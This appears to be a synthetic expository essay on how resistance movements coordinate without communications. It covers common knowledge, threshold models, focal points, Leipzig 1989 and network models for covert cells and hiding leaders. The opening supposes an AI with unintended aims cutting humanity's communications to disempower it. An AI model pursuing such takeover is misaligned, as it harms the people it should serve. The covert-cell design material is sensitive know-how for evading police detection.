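# Organizing Resistance After Communications and Infrastructure Are Lost

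## What a resistance needs in order to act together

Resistance to a power whose rule people refuse to accept ranges from boycotts and underground newspapers to sabotage and guerrilla war. Most of it requires people to coordinate the time, place and purpose of their actions. A general strike, for example, requires thousands of workers to stay home on the same morning. People now coordinate by telephone, internet and broadcasting, all of which need electricity. An opponent can destroy these systems, switch them off, or keep them running and listen in.

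It is unclear whether organized opposition can survive when a hostile power takes away its communications and infrastructure. That power may be an invading army, a government at war with its own citizens, or an artificial intelligence with aims that its makers never intended. A reader commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay about AI disempowering humanity, thought such an AI would need only to remove people's access to information and communication. People did plot revolts for thousands of years before anyone had a telephone, but their rulers had no telephones either. A power that cuts its opponents' communications normally keeps its own.

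### Three things people call resilience

Writers on war and disaster often use the word "resilience" for this whole subject. Fiala (2022), in *Communicating the resistance*, defines it as the will and ability to withstand outside pressure or recover from it, and calls it the foundation of resistance. Special Operations Command Europe's *Resistance Operating Concept* (2019), a planning document for countries that fear occupation, covers resilience and resistance in separate chapters. Everyday usage is looser. People call a city resilient when neighbors share food and water after the power fails, when residents tell an interviewer they will never surrender, or when a few of them secretly plan to blow up a bridge.

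Surviving together, refusing to give in, and planning joint action require different things. Neighbors who help each other survive usually work in the open, within walking distance, with nobody trying to stop them. A person can refuse to give in without contact with anyone. Planning joint action against an opponent requires both contact with other people and concealment from the opponent, and each makes the other harder. A city can therefore feed itself and stay defiant through a whole winter without anyone in it having organized an act against the enemy.

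Germany in the last years of the Second World War shows that widespread discontent may not lead to action. The discontent there was with the country's own government, but the lesson carries over. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender. Most workers nevertheless kept working. In a police state, the report notes, there is "a wide difference between dissatisfaction and expressed opposition." The survey's fuller report, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), estimates that three-quarters of Germans thought the war lost by the beginning of 1944. It rests mainly on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 towns and cities. These took place in June and July 1945, when Germans had every reason to tell interviewers from the winning side that they had doubted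 early. But the survey's staff also read the Nazi authorities' own morale reports and 2,200 captured letters, which the interviewers could not have influenced. The survey found organized opposition groups in most German cities, but they did not seriously endanger the war effort until the last months, when military defeat, lost territory and economic chaos arrived together.

The political scientist Roger Petersen ranks people's involvement for or against a regime on a scale from minus three to plus three, which Gureckas (2005) describes in a *Book Review* for the journal *Lituanus*. Zero is neutrality, and a population may still be there even if nine in ten people tell a pollster they will never submit. At plus one, a person takes small risks, such as writing graffiti or attending a rally. At plus two, she belongs to an armed unit based in her own locality or directly supports one, and at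 plus three she fights full time as a guerrilla or joins an armed insurrection. The negative side runs from attending the regime's rallies (minus one) to serving in its armed forces or taking part in executions (minus three). Petersen (2001), in *Mechanisms and Process*, argues that different mechanisms drive each step. The small public acts at plus one matter because they show would-be rebels how many people around them accept some risk, but those acts are still unorganized.

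Definitions of resistance differ in how much organization they require. The *Resistance Operating Concept* requires a whole-of-society effort under a legally established government. Petit (2022) quotes that definition in *Finding Order in Chaos* but uses a broader one that covers individuals and groups, official or not, who share the goal of resisting an invader or an illegitimate ruler. Petit, who teaches resistance planning to US special forces and their allies, also assumes that these people act under threat of surveillance, arrest or death. The broader definition better suits a question about lost communications, because a power able to cut off a whole country may leave no government able to lead.

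### Four tasks

Organizers have to let people learn that others will act. Tenants who would each withhold rent if the rest of the building did may all pay, even if they are all furious with the landlord, because none of them can tell what the others will do. They lack something close to what philosophers call common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, which exists when everyone in a group knows something. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that the others know it, knows that they know that the others know it, and so on indefinitely. If every student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late, that fact is mutual knowledge, but each may think she alone has heard. It becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud.

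Telling people what they already know can change what they do, as an old puzzle in the encyclopedia shows. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. With *k* messy diners, the same reasoning takes *k* rings, and it cannot start without the announcement.

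A study by Arias, described by the Stanford research center CASBS, found something similar outside puzzles. It tested how a radio soap opera affected people's attitudes to violence against women. Listening alone at home on a CD player had no significant effect, but hearing the program over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. The economist Michael Chwe, author of *Rational Ritual*, a book on common knowledge, attributes the difference to public listeners knowing that others were hearing it too. They may also have talked about it afterwards. Changing an opinion is much easier than risking prison, but people can still hold community meetings without electricity.

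Common knowledge in the strict sense requires an infinite chain of "she knows that I know," which nobody follows. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people may not have such knowledge at all, and holds that only ideally rational people share it. In practice, tenants or rebels need only a fair confidence that enough of the others have heard the message and expect them to act on it.

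Members of a resistance also have to agree on a time and place, because two people can trust each other and still fail to meet. The standard example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, any floor will do as long as both pick it, so each has to guess what the other will guess. In the encyclopedia's version, both love coffee and know this about each other, so they meet at the coffee bar. The couple are helped by years of shared habits, which strangers recruited into a secret organization would not have.

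A resistance also has to get people and supplies to where they are useful, often over some distance. Without communications, people who could help when a vehicle breaks down may not know they are needed. Petit lists the normal functions of military command as planning, directing, coordinating, synchronizing, monitoring, supporting and assessing. Armies reduce the need for messages by stating an intent beforehand, such as that no enemy soldier is to cross a certain river, and leaving separated units to work out the rest. This helps, but a unit still needs a message to learn that its ammunition has gone to the wrong village. Petit sees a similar need for command in the history of the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 1998. After British forces broke up its command, its operations became more local, more random and less frequent. Much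 else changed in Northern Ireland over those years, so the case is only suggestive.

Last, people who receive a message have to know that it is genuine. A parent who gets a text from an unknown number, supposedly from a child who has lost a phone and needs money, can check by calling the child's old number. When the lines are dead, false messages can still arrive on paper or by word of mouth, but people can't check them as quickly. UN Geneva (2026) notes that rumors and unverified content spread more easily when shutdowns cut off journalists and public authorities. Rebels suffer from this but also exploit it. According to Lewis's *How Insurgency Begins*, new rebel groups in Uganda sought small, easy victories over government forces partly because these made good material for boastful rumors that nearby villagers could not verify.

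Everyday examples like the couple in the department store mislead here, because the couple want to be found, while a resistance has to do all of this with its opponent looking for it. Everyone who learns the time and place can give them away, and a few informants can destroy a young group. Lewis argues that new rebels need the civilians around them to keep their secrets more than they need food, money or recruits from them.

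### Four conditions of loss

"The network went down" can describe very different situations, and evidence from one of them may say little about another.

The loss is usually partial, affecting only some districts, some services or some weeks. Shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts of internet or phone service by whoever controls the network, are common. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, from the digital-rights group Access Now, records 313 in 52 countries that year, 75 of which were still in place at the start of 2026. But the Internet Society (2026) finds that India's shutdowns are almost all regional, often confined to particular districts. Even cuts that last for years, such as those in Myanmar and Ethiopia reported in CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*, tend to cover a limited area, so somebody can carry a message across the boundary.

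In a total loss, people cannot reach any working network. The closest recent cases are nationwide internet shutdowns. The Taliban ordered one in Afghanistan in September and October 2025, and the Iranian authorities imposed a near-total blackout during protests in January 2026, according to UN Geneva. Access Now's *KeepItOn 2025 Internet Shutdowns Report* (2026) calls Iran's the longest and most comprehensive nationwide shutdown. An internet shutdown is still narrower than losing internet, telephones and electricity together.

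A captured network still works, but the opponent runs it or reads its traffic. Petit describes a similar case in Ukraine, where in 2014 and again in 2022 Russian forces located Ukrainian units by their radio and other electronic signals and then struck them. Some units stopped transmitting, which crippled their ability to communicate, coordinate and maneuver. A civilian whose messages the police can read is in a somewhat different position from soldiers at a front whose signals reveal their location, but she faces much the same choice. She can use the network and risk exposure, or stay off it and go without, even though her equipment works. An opponent who runs or reads a network may gain more by leaving it on than by shutting it down.

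Finally, loss can coincide with close physical control, when police, guards or soldiers stand near enough to see who meets whom. Wartime Germany had a good deal of both. Bombing deprived a fifth of civilians, some 20 million people, of water, gas or electricity, many of them for long periods. In 1944 alone, the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested roughly one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offense. The Strategic Bombing Survey credits terror and propaganda above all with keeping low morale from turning into subversion. It also credits German habits of obedience, an explanation typical of its time and hard to test. Morale was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in similar towns with much lighter damage, which the survey attributes partly to the heaviest bombing leaving people apathetic and so easier for the regime to control. If that is right, deprivation and policing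 reinforced each other, and we can't tell from Germany what deprivation would have done alone.

Almost no historical case involves a total and permanent loss everywhere at once. Iran's blackout was limited to Iran. Germans under bombardment listened more and more to forbidden radio stations, which gave them some information the regime didn't control. Nearly every resistance that historians have studied had something outside its opponent's control, such as a border, a foreign transmitter, or an army that might one day arrive. An opponent that cut communications across the whole world would remove that too, and we can only extrapolate from past cases to that situation.

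### Failed movements and missing records

Learning from past movements is also difficult because those that fail early leave few traces. Lewis tried to find every rebel group formed in Uganda since 1986 and counted sixteen. Twelve of them never held a base in the country for more than a month or two. The Correlates of War dataset includes only one of the sixteen, the Lord's Resistance Army, which lasted more than two decades. A more detailed dataset from Uppsala and Oslo includes seven. The major datasets include a conflict only after at least 25 recorded battle deaths in a year, and a group that the army destroys within weeks rarely reaches that number. Someone using only the first dataset would conclude that Ugandan rebel groups are very hard to defeat, although three in four collapsed almost at once. Lewis also reviewed 189 quantitative articles on civil conflict and found that 147 relied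 on these datasets or similar ones.

The same thing happens with unarmed movements, perhaps more severely, since a failed campaign without bloodshed attracts little attention abroad. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examined the best-known finding in the field, the claim in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Their data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Lehoucq had earlier identified thirteen missing South American campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion. Dworschak simulated the effect of such gaps and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful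 Resistance?*, question the same finding on other grounds, including misreported results and sensitivity to small changes in the statistical model. They add that none of this shows nonviolence backfiring. For anyone asking whether people can organize without communications, the main concern is that so few missing cases could change the answer.

Histories of famous undergrounds therefore show that organizing under terrible conditions is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it works. They may also miss some successes, since a group that did its work, kept no written records and never lost a member to the police would be just as hard to find as one that failed. Lewis's count suggests that poor communications did not prevent rebel groups from starting, since they often form in remote places with little media presence or internet access. On her account, whether they lasted depended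 mostly on whether the villagers around them talked to the government.

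## Theory and experiments on coordinating without talking

### Why similar crowds behave differently

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) models mathematically how people decide whether to join a collective action. A simple case is tenants who would each withhold rent if enough of the others did. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must already be acting before she joins. Someone who would riot alone has a threshold of 0, while a respectable citizen with a lot to lose might have one of 80 or 90 percent. The threshold is the point where the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks usually shrink as a crowd grows, because each rioter is less likely to be caught by the police.

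His best-known example has 100 people standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the window still breaks but nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on while "a demented troublemaker" broke a window, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

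Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share already acting at time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and growth stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also considers crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. Under his equation, the riot stalls at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everybody joins if it is 13. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people willing to act early.

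In the square, everyone can see how many others have joined, but under a hostile power most people can't. Lost communications can be modeled by supposing that each of the original 100 people sees only half of those who are acting. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins only after two people have started. Only one has, so the riot ends there, even though everyone is as willing to join as before.

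Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a small amount of randomness in individuals' behavior makes the outcome depend less on exactly who is present. Presumably someone acts on impulse or misjudges the size of the crowd, and so fills a gap that would otherwise have stopped the crowd from growing.

People's thresholds can't be observed directly, especially in a dictatorship. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants out of fear of the consequences of telling the truth. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that a regime can look secure while most of its subjects would abandon it as soon as enough others did. The secret police and the dissidents may both be unaware of this. When pollsters asked East Germans a few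 months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, since a revolt can be attributed to hidden discontent and the absence of one to thresholds that were too high. Kuran accepts that such revolutions will continue to surprise people.

When opponents of a regime are hidden from one another, a public event can help more than a private message, as with the soap opera on the village loudspeaker. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* makes the same argument about ceremonies and rallies. Under occupation, a rally also lets the police see who attends.

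### Confirming a plan over an unreliable channel

Private messages have a more serious problem than slowness, usually illustrated by a story about two generals whose divisions are camped on either side of an enemy. The generals will win if they attack together, but the enemy will destroy either division if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends word to attack at dawn. She doesn't know whether it arrived, so she wants a confirmation before she risks her troops. The second general sends one, but he doesn't know whether it reached her. If it didn't, she will stay in camp and he will attack alone, so he wants her to confirm that she received it. She then has to wait for him to confirm that he received her second message.

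Sending more messages never solves this. Suppose some exchange with a fixed number of messages guaranteed that the generals always act alike and that both attack when every message gets through, and take the shortest such exchange. Whoever sends the last message gets no reply, so that general will attack without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if the message is lost, or the two would act differently. The last message then makes no difference, and leaving it out gives a shorter exchange that works just as well, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

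*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that even good odds, short of certainty, may not be enough for the generals to attack together. In the generals' terms, only the first general can see whether the enemy is weak enough to attack, and usually it is not. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to the second general's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, until one gets lost. In this example, one message in a hundred is lost. Each general then sees how many messages his or her own computer sent and decides whether to attack. A general who stays in camp loses nothing, but one who attacks alone loses more than a joint victory would gain.

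The argument starts with the case where the second general has received no message. This is probably because the enemy is strong and there was nothing to send, so he stays in camp.

The first general also stays in camp when she has seen a weak enemy but received no confirmation. Over 10,000 mornings with a weak enemy, her message gets lost 100 times. It arrives the other 9,900 times, but the confirmation gets lost on 99 of those. So when she hears nothing, the odds are 100 to 99 that her message never arrived and the second general is staying in camp. If she attacked, she would be slightly more likely than not to fight alone, and she would lose more from a defeat than she would gain from a victory.

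Suppose the second general received her message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, his confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than her answer to it. If his confirmation was lost, she is in the position just described and will stay in camp, so he stays too. The same argument applies at every later step. After fifty messages, both know that the enemy is weak, both know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, yet neither attacks. Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical.

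In practice, many people will act on a level or two of "he knows that I know," though they are more likely to act when the knowledge is public. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one from working together, which they received only if their partner made the same choice. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns without knowing whether the butcher would make hot dogs. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10 percent took the risk when, as far as they knew, only they had heard that day's price. Just under half did when they also knew something about what the butcher knew, and people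 took the risk most often when a loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone.

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other looking, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that a thought with eighteen layers of "she knows that I know" was justified, although nobody could follow the sentence. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 percent still agreed. An earlier study of 60 people, using written stories, produced a similar but weaker pattern. People apparently take a public event to justify every layer at once, and some do the same with things that only they have seen.

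That mistake could help start a movement if enough people wrongly assume that others share their information and act on it. It could also send one person into the street alone. The guards in the cartoon had no decision to make, so we can't learn from the study which outcome is more common.

In theory, coordination is easier when it doesn't depend on a chain of replies. In Rubinstein's game, messages go back and forth, and whoever sent the last one can't be sure it arrived. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can rationally take the risk if few enough messages get lost. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, cites a related result. A group can behave almost as if it had common knowledge if everyone is nearly certain of something, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain,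 and so on. By this reasoning, a church bell that almost everybody hears is more useful than a long exchange of couriers, as long as people agreed beforehand what the bell means.

*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two people. It finds that coordination can still fail when members meet publicly among themselves but never all at once. An underground movement divided into small groups has good reasons never to gather everyone in one room.

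### Meeting without arranging to

People who can't exchange messages can still try to guess the same thing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reports asking people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City on a certain day, with no agreed place and no way to get in touch. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such choices, now called focal points, stand out to everyone involved, and each person expects them to stand out to the others. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central. *Communication and action predictability* suggests Karl's Church for people who lose each other in Vienna. Someone who had never been to either city would be unlikely to guess right.

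In 1994, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran a more careful version of Schelling's informal survey. They asked one group to pick any answer to an open question, and another to try to match the answer of an unseen partner. When the question was to name a day of the year, the first group's answers were spread across the year, while many in the second group chose Christmas Day. The comparison separates answers that just come to mind from answers people choose because they expect others to choose them.

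*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with 301 Americans recruited online. Each person answered twelve questions asking for things like a city, a flower or a positive number, and could win a one-dollar bonus. Pairs in the group that simply picked answers matched 14 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent in the group whose bonus depended on matching, and 4 percent in the group whose bonus depended on giving different answers.

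A 31 percent match rate is far better than chance, since two people who name a city at random will almost never agree, but whether it is enough depends on the task. If two people match 31 percent of the time, five people will all give the same answer at most about one time in twenty, which is too unreliable for a sabotage team that needs all five members at the same bridge. A demonstration doesn't need everyone to choose the same place. At that match rate, between a third and just over half of people must be giving the most popular answer, and that share of a city's discontented residents would be enough to form a crowd in one square.

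The games described so far reward both players equally wherever they meet. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, tests what happens when the rewards differ. In one game, from the paper's web appendix, participants imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student, and each had to choose between the Sears Tower, then the most famous building in Chicago, and the less famous AT&T Building. When the payoffs were equal, the Sears Tower's fame frequently helped people coordinate. When one player did even slightly better at one building and the other player at the other, fame helped much less, and many pairs failed to meet.

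One explanation is that people consider what the other person wants instead of what stands out. If I prefer the Sears Tower and you prefer the AT&T Building, each of us may expect the other to go to their own favorite, so I go to yours and you go to mine. In later experiments, larger sums of money made people converge more often when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

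This matters for resistance because danger is rarely equal. Whoever arrives first, carries the explosives or lives closest to the police station risks more than the rest, so members, unlike the couple in the department store, have reasons to prefer different plans.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to people who may die for a wrong guess, because no ethics board would allow an experiment with those stakes. Participants who fail to match lose a dollar or an imaginary sum. Fear might make people more cautious than the players in these games, so that fewer act at every level of confidence, or it might focus them on the one thing everybody needs. Participants also know that a partner exists and is trying to match them, which someone isolated under occupation does not know. The experiments establish only that people can converge without talking, that they do so more when an event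 is public, and that small conflicts of interest make it harder.

### Leipzig in 1989

Leipzig, in East Germany, is the case researchers most often use to test these ideas against a real dictatorship. The Church of St. Nicholas had held prayers for peace on Monday evenings for years. By the autumn of 1989, people were gathering outside afterwards and marching. Several thousand marched in late September and about 70,000 on October 9. The numbers kept growing until the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

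No organization could have summoned the 70,000 people who protested in Leipzig, but anyone who wanted to join already knew where to go and when. Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 for *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993). They found that having friends who were critical of the regime did more to bring people to the protests than belonging to opposition groups. The survey came after the protesters had won, when people had reason to remember themselves as braver or better connected than they had been.

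In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studies how the marches grew and argues that people learned from each Monday's turnout how widespread discontent was. Who marched mattered as well as how many, because people could infer much more about the rest of the city when ordinary citizens joined than when only known radicals marched. This is close to Granovetter's square, with a week between steps.

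It is also close to Kuran's account, and it is hard to separate the two using the marches. People may have come because they learned that others shared their opinion or because a crowd of 70,000 is safer than one of 5,000, and probably for both reasons. Much else was changing that autumn, with thousands of East Germans leaving through Hungary and the Soviet leadership showing little interest in rescuing the government.

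The Leipzig protests are an incomplete test of organizing without communications. They suggest that a familiar place and hour can replace an invitation. But most East Germans could watch West German television, which showed secretly filmed pictures of the October 9 march the next day, and telephones and electricity still worked. Without these, people in Leipzig would still have seen the Monday crowd and talked about it, but people elsewhere would have had to wait for travelers to bring the news.

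### What the opponent can also guess

The East German authorities also knew that protesters gathered on Monday evenings. On October 9 they had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen in Leipzig but in the end did not use them against the crowd. Had they opened fire, as the Chinese government had in Beijing four months earlier, Leipzig would now be an example of the danger of a focal point.

Governments can act before a crowd gathers. In *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, Truex (2019) studied detentions of dissidents in China from 1998 to 2014. He argues that certain dates are natural focal points for protest and that the regime, which can foresee them as well as anyone, detains likely organizers beforehand and holds them until the date has passed. Repression therefore rises and falls in predictable cycles. These detentions tend to be shorter than others and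 to involve less formal criminal procedure, which Truex calls "catch-and-release". His analysis of detentions in Tibet indicates that the dates may also differ by group or issue. Made in China Journal's *Permanent Crackdown on Student and Worker Activist* (2019) reports a case consistent with this argument. Six Marxist university students in China planned to mark Labour Day by working alongside workers, and disappeared just before the first of May.

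*Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies*, also about China, describes a trade-off in protesting on well-known dates. Such a date helps protesters find each other, but it also helps the government prepare by jailing activists, deploying forces or censoring the media. Which effect is larger depends on how easily people can organize openly. When it's easy, they can choose a day the police don't expect. Guessing the same date matters most when open organizing is hard, as it is for people without working communications, so they may have to use the obvious date even though the police will be ready for it.

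People with a shared past could also use something obvious only to themselves, like the coffee bar in the earlier example. Old classmates might all think of the same field, and members of a parish might think of the same saint's day. This works only as long as none of them talks to the police.

An opponent without that shared past might try to predict such choices with a language model. The evidence on whether this would work is indirect. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, each of sixteen models matched a copy of itself much more often than people matched each other, with an average rate of 72 percent against 31. Two different models matched 52 percent of the time. But the models were matching each other, which is a different skill from predicting what stands out to a frightened person. Telling a model that its partner was a person made little difference to its results.

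*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twenty models with people who had answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham, about fifty in each experiment. The models matched the people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer often depended on culture. They tended to choose the option in the middle. More reasoning did not help, but an instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above. If one added instruction is enough, a machine opponent may soon be able to predict many of the choices people make by relying on shared culture. Most of the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not need the instruction.

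Aharon and colleagues also had models guess where missing hikers were found, using maps of 65 real searches. In cases where one model judged that the hiker had ended up near a landmark, such as a trail junction or a stream crossing, the best instructions reduced the average error from 2,580 meters to 2,410. Over all 65 cases they reduced it by only 11 meters, which would be of limited use to a search party. But lost hikers are not trying to meet anybody, whereas people who are trying to meet have to choose a place that others will think of. An opponent also doesn't need to name the exact place, because it can watch the ten likeliest while the people who want to meet have to settle on one.

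## Network models of secret cells, compared with real organizations

Strangers can gather in a square on an obvious date by guessing what the others will do, but to plan a series of attacks on a railway, some of them must be in contact. Every contact gives the police a way to get from one member to the next. Many secret organizations therefore divide into cells, small groups whose members know few or no people outside the group. Compartmentation is the wider practice of limiting what each member knows, which also limits what a captive can reveal, even under torture.

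### What cells cost

The Provisional IRA adopted cells in the late 1970s to improve its security. Horgan and Taylor (1997), in *The provisional Irish republican army*, describe a typical cell as four volunteers under one officer. In theory, each volunteer knew only that officer's identity, and the officer knew only one person above him. Much of their account comes from security sources, and it probably describes how cells were meant to work better than how they did work.

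Orders that travel down a chain of single contacts take longer, and one missing person can stop them. Cells also duplicate work. According to Horgan and Taylor, each IRA cell had to arrange its own money, transport and safe houses. Secrecy can also discourage helpers. The IRA's intelligence manual warned that people who passed on information might stop if nobody acted on it, since they couldn't know why.

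Leaders can also be unaware of what their members are doing. In June 1996, IRA members shot dead an Irish detective during an attempted robbery in County Limerick, and the organization's ruling council denied responsibility. It later emerged that an operations commander at the IRA's own headquarters had approved the robbery. Horgan and Taylor see this as an apparent breakdown in communication, though the council also had political reasons to deny responsibility.

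The arrest of a linking member does a different kind of damage. If one officer is a cell's only contact with the rest of the organization, his arrest leaves the other members free and perhaps unidentified, but without orders or supplies. For them, the effect is much like losing phone service.

### A score for secrecy and communication

In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) give every possible network an information score and a secrecy score, and look for the network with the highest product of the two. The product comes from bargaining theory. *Terrorist Network* (2013) describes it as a bargain between two people, one responsible for secrecy and the other for the flow of information.

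*Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) gives the definitions of the information and secrecy scores. For a group of *n* people, the information score is the number of pairs divided by the total number of steps on the shortest routes between them. It equals 1 when everyone is in direct contact with everyone else. The secrecy score is the average share of the group that remains unexposed after the opponent captures one member. If the captured member has *d* contacts, and each is exposed with probability *p*, that share is (*n* − 1 − *pd*)/*n*.

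In a star of seven people, the person in the center knows the other six, who know only her. Of the 21 pairs, 6 are one step apart and 15 are two steps apart, for a total of 36 steps, so the information score is 21/36, or 0.58. If the opponent is equally likely to capture anyone and a captive names every contact, capturing the center exposes the whole group, while capturing anyone else exposes only that person and the center, leaving five of the seven safe. The average share left safe is 30/49, or 0.61.

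In a ring of seven people, each person knows two neighbors, the 21 pairs are an average of two steps apart, and any capture exposes three people, including the one captured. If all seven know each other, every pair is one step apart, but one capture exposes everybody.

| Seven people | Information | Secrecy, equal risk of capture | Product | Secrecy, risk rising with contacts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
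| Star | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Ring | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Everyone connected | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The star has the highest product when everyone runs the same risk, but an opponent rarely catches people at random. Someone who meets six others is easier to notice than someone who meets one. In a second version of the model, the risk of capture is proportional to a person's number of contacts plus one. The center of the star then has a 37 percent chance of being caught, up from 14 percent, and the star's product falls to 0.26. The ring's product stays at 0.286 because all its members have the same number of contacts, and one extra link across the ring raises it to 0.288. This fits the general finding by Lindelauf and colleagues that the best structure in this version is a reinforced ring or a wheel. For groups of 25 or 40, computer searches produce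 something more like a set of cells.

The scores also depend on *p*, the chance that a contact is discovered. When *p* is 0.2 and everyone runs the same risk, seven people who all know each other score 0.69 and the star scores 0.47. The scores are equal when *p* is 0.5, and the star scores higher above that. A group that the police can't easily map therefore loses little by letting all its members talk to each other.

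Phone records make it easy to find out who knows whom. An opponent that destroys the telephone network loses this source, so *p* may fall while messages also get slower. If it leaves the network running and reads the traffic, *p* may be close to 1. Small changes in *p* can matter a great deal. Chuang and D'Orsogna cite an estimate that a group whose members all know each other will probably be found once it has more than 1/(2*p*²) members. That is 50 people if the police detect one link in ten, and about 12 if they detect one in five.

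I wouldn't read much into the exact shapes, because they depend on how one defines the scores. When Lindelauf and colleagues measured information by the two members farthest apart instead of by the average pair, the best networks looked more like windmills. The secrecy score also counts only exposure. If the center of a star is captured and says nothing, the other six are safe but have no contact with each other, while a ring that loses one member stays connected. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) examines this kind of damage and finds that networks which balance secrecy and information hold up well when the opponent removes their best-connected members.

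### Hiding a leader

In the model so far, all members are equally worth catching. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) instead models a leader who designs a network and then chooses a place in it. The police can see the whole network but not which place is the leader's. They inspect one person and see all of that person's contacts. If the leader is that person or one of the contacts, the police catch him. Otherwise, they remove the person they inspected, and the leader is better off the more people he can still reach.

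The best network takes one of two forms, though some members may be left with no contacts. The first is a ring. If it has twelve people, any inspection covers three of them, so the police have a 3 in 12 chance of finding the leader. If they miss, the remaining eleven people are still connected. In the second form, half of the people make up a well-connected core, and each of the others knows one core member. The leader hides among the outer six and the police search the core, so their chance is 2 in 12. But if they miss, the core member they remove leaves an outer member cut off, and only ten people remain connected. A leader who mainly fears capture should therefore prefer the core network, and one who mainly needs the organization to keep working should prefer the ring.

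Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, explain both hierarchies and cells by the same trade-off between internal efficiency and exposure. In a later version of their model, as Bloch and colleagues summarize it, the best structure is either a set of isolated pairs or a network with one member as the hub for information, depending on whether how much members cooperate affects their chance of being detected by the police.

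Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to hide a leader within an existing network. Analysts often rank people by their number of contacts, so followers could push a leader down the ranking by adding contacts among themselves. Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the fewest additions needed is NP-complete, so no fast method is expected to work in every case. Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks*, show the same for a subtler ranking based on how deep a person sits inside a tightly knit group. The problem is easy for the simple count of contacts, however, if the leaders have few contacts. They also give a fast method that never needs more than twice the minimum number of additions and usually came close to the minimum in their tests.

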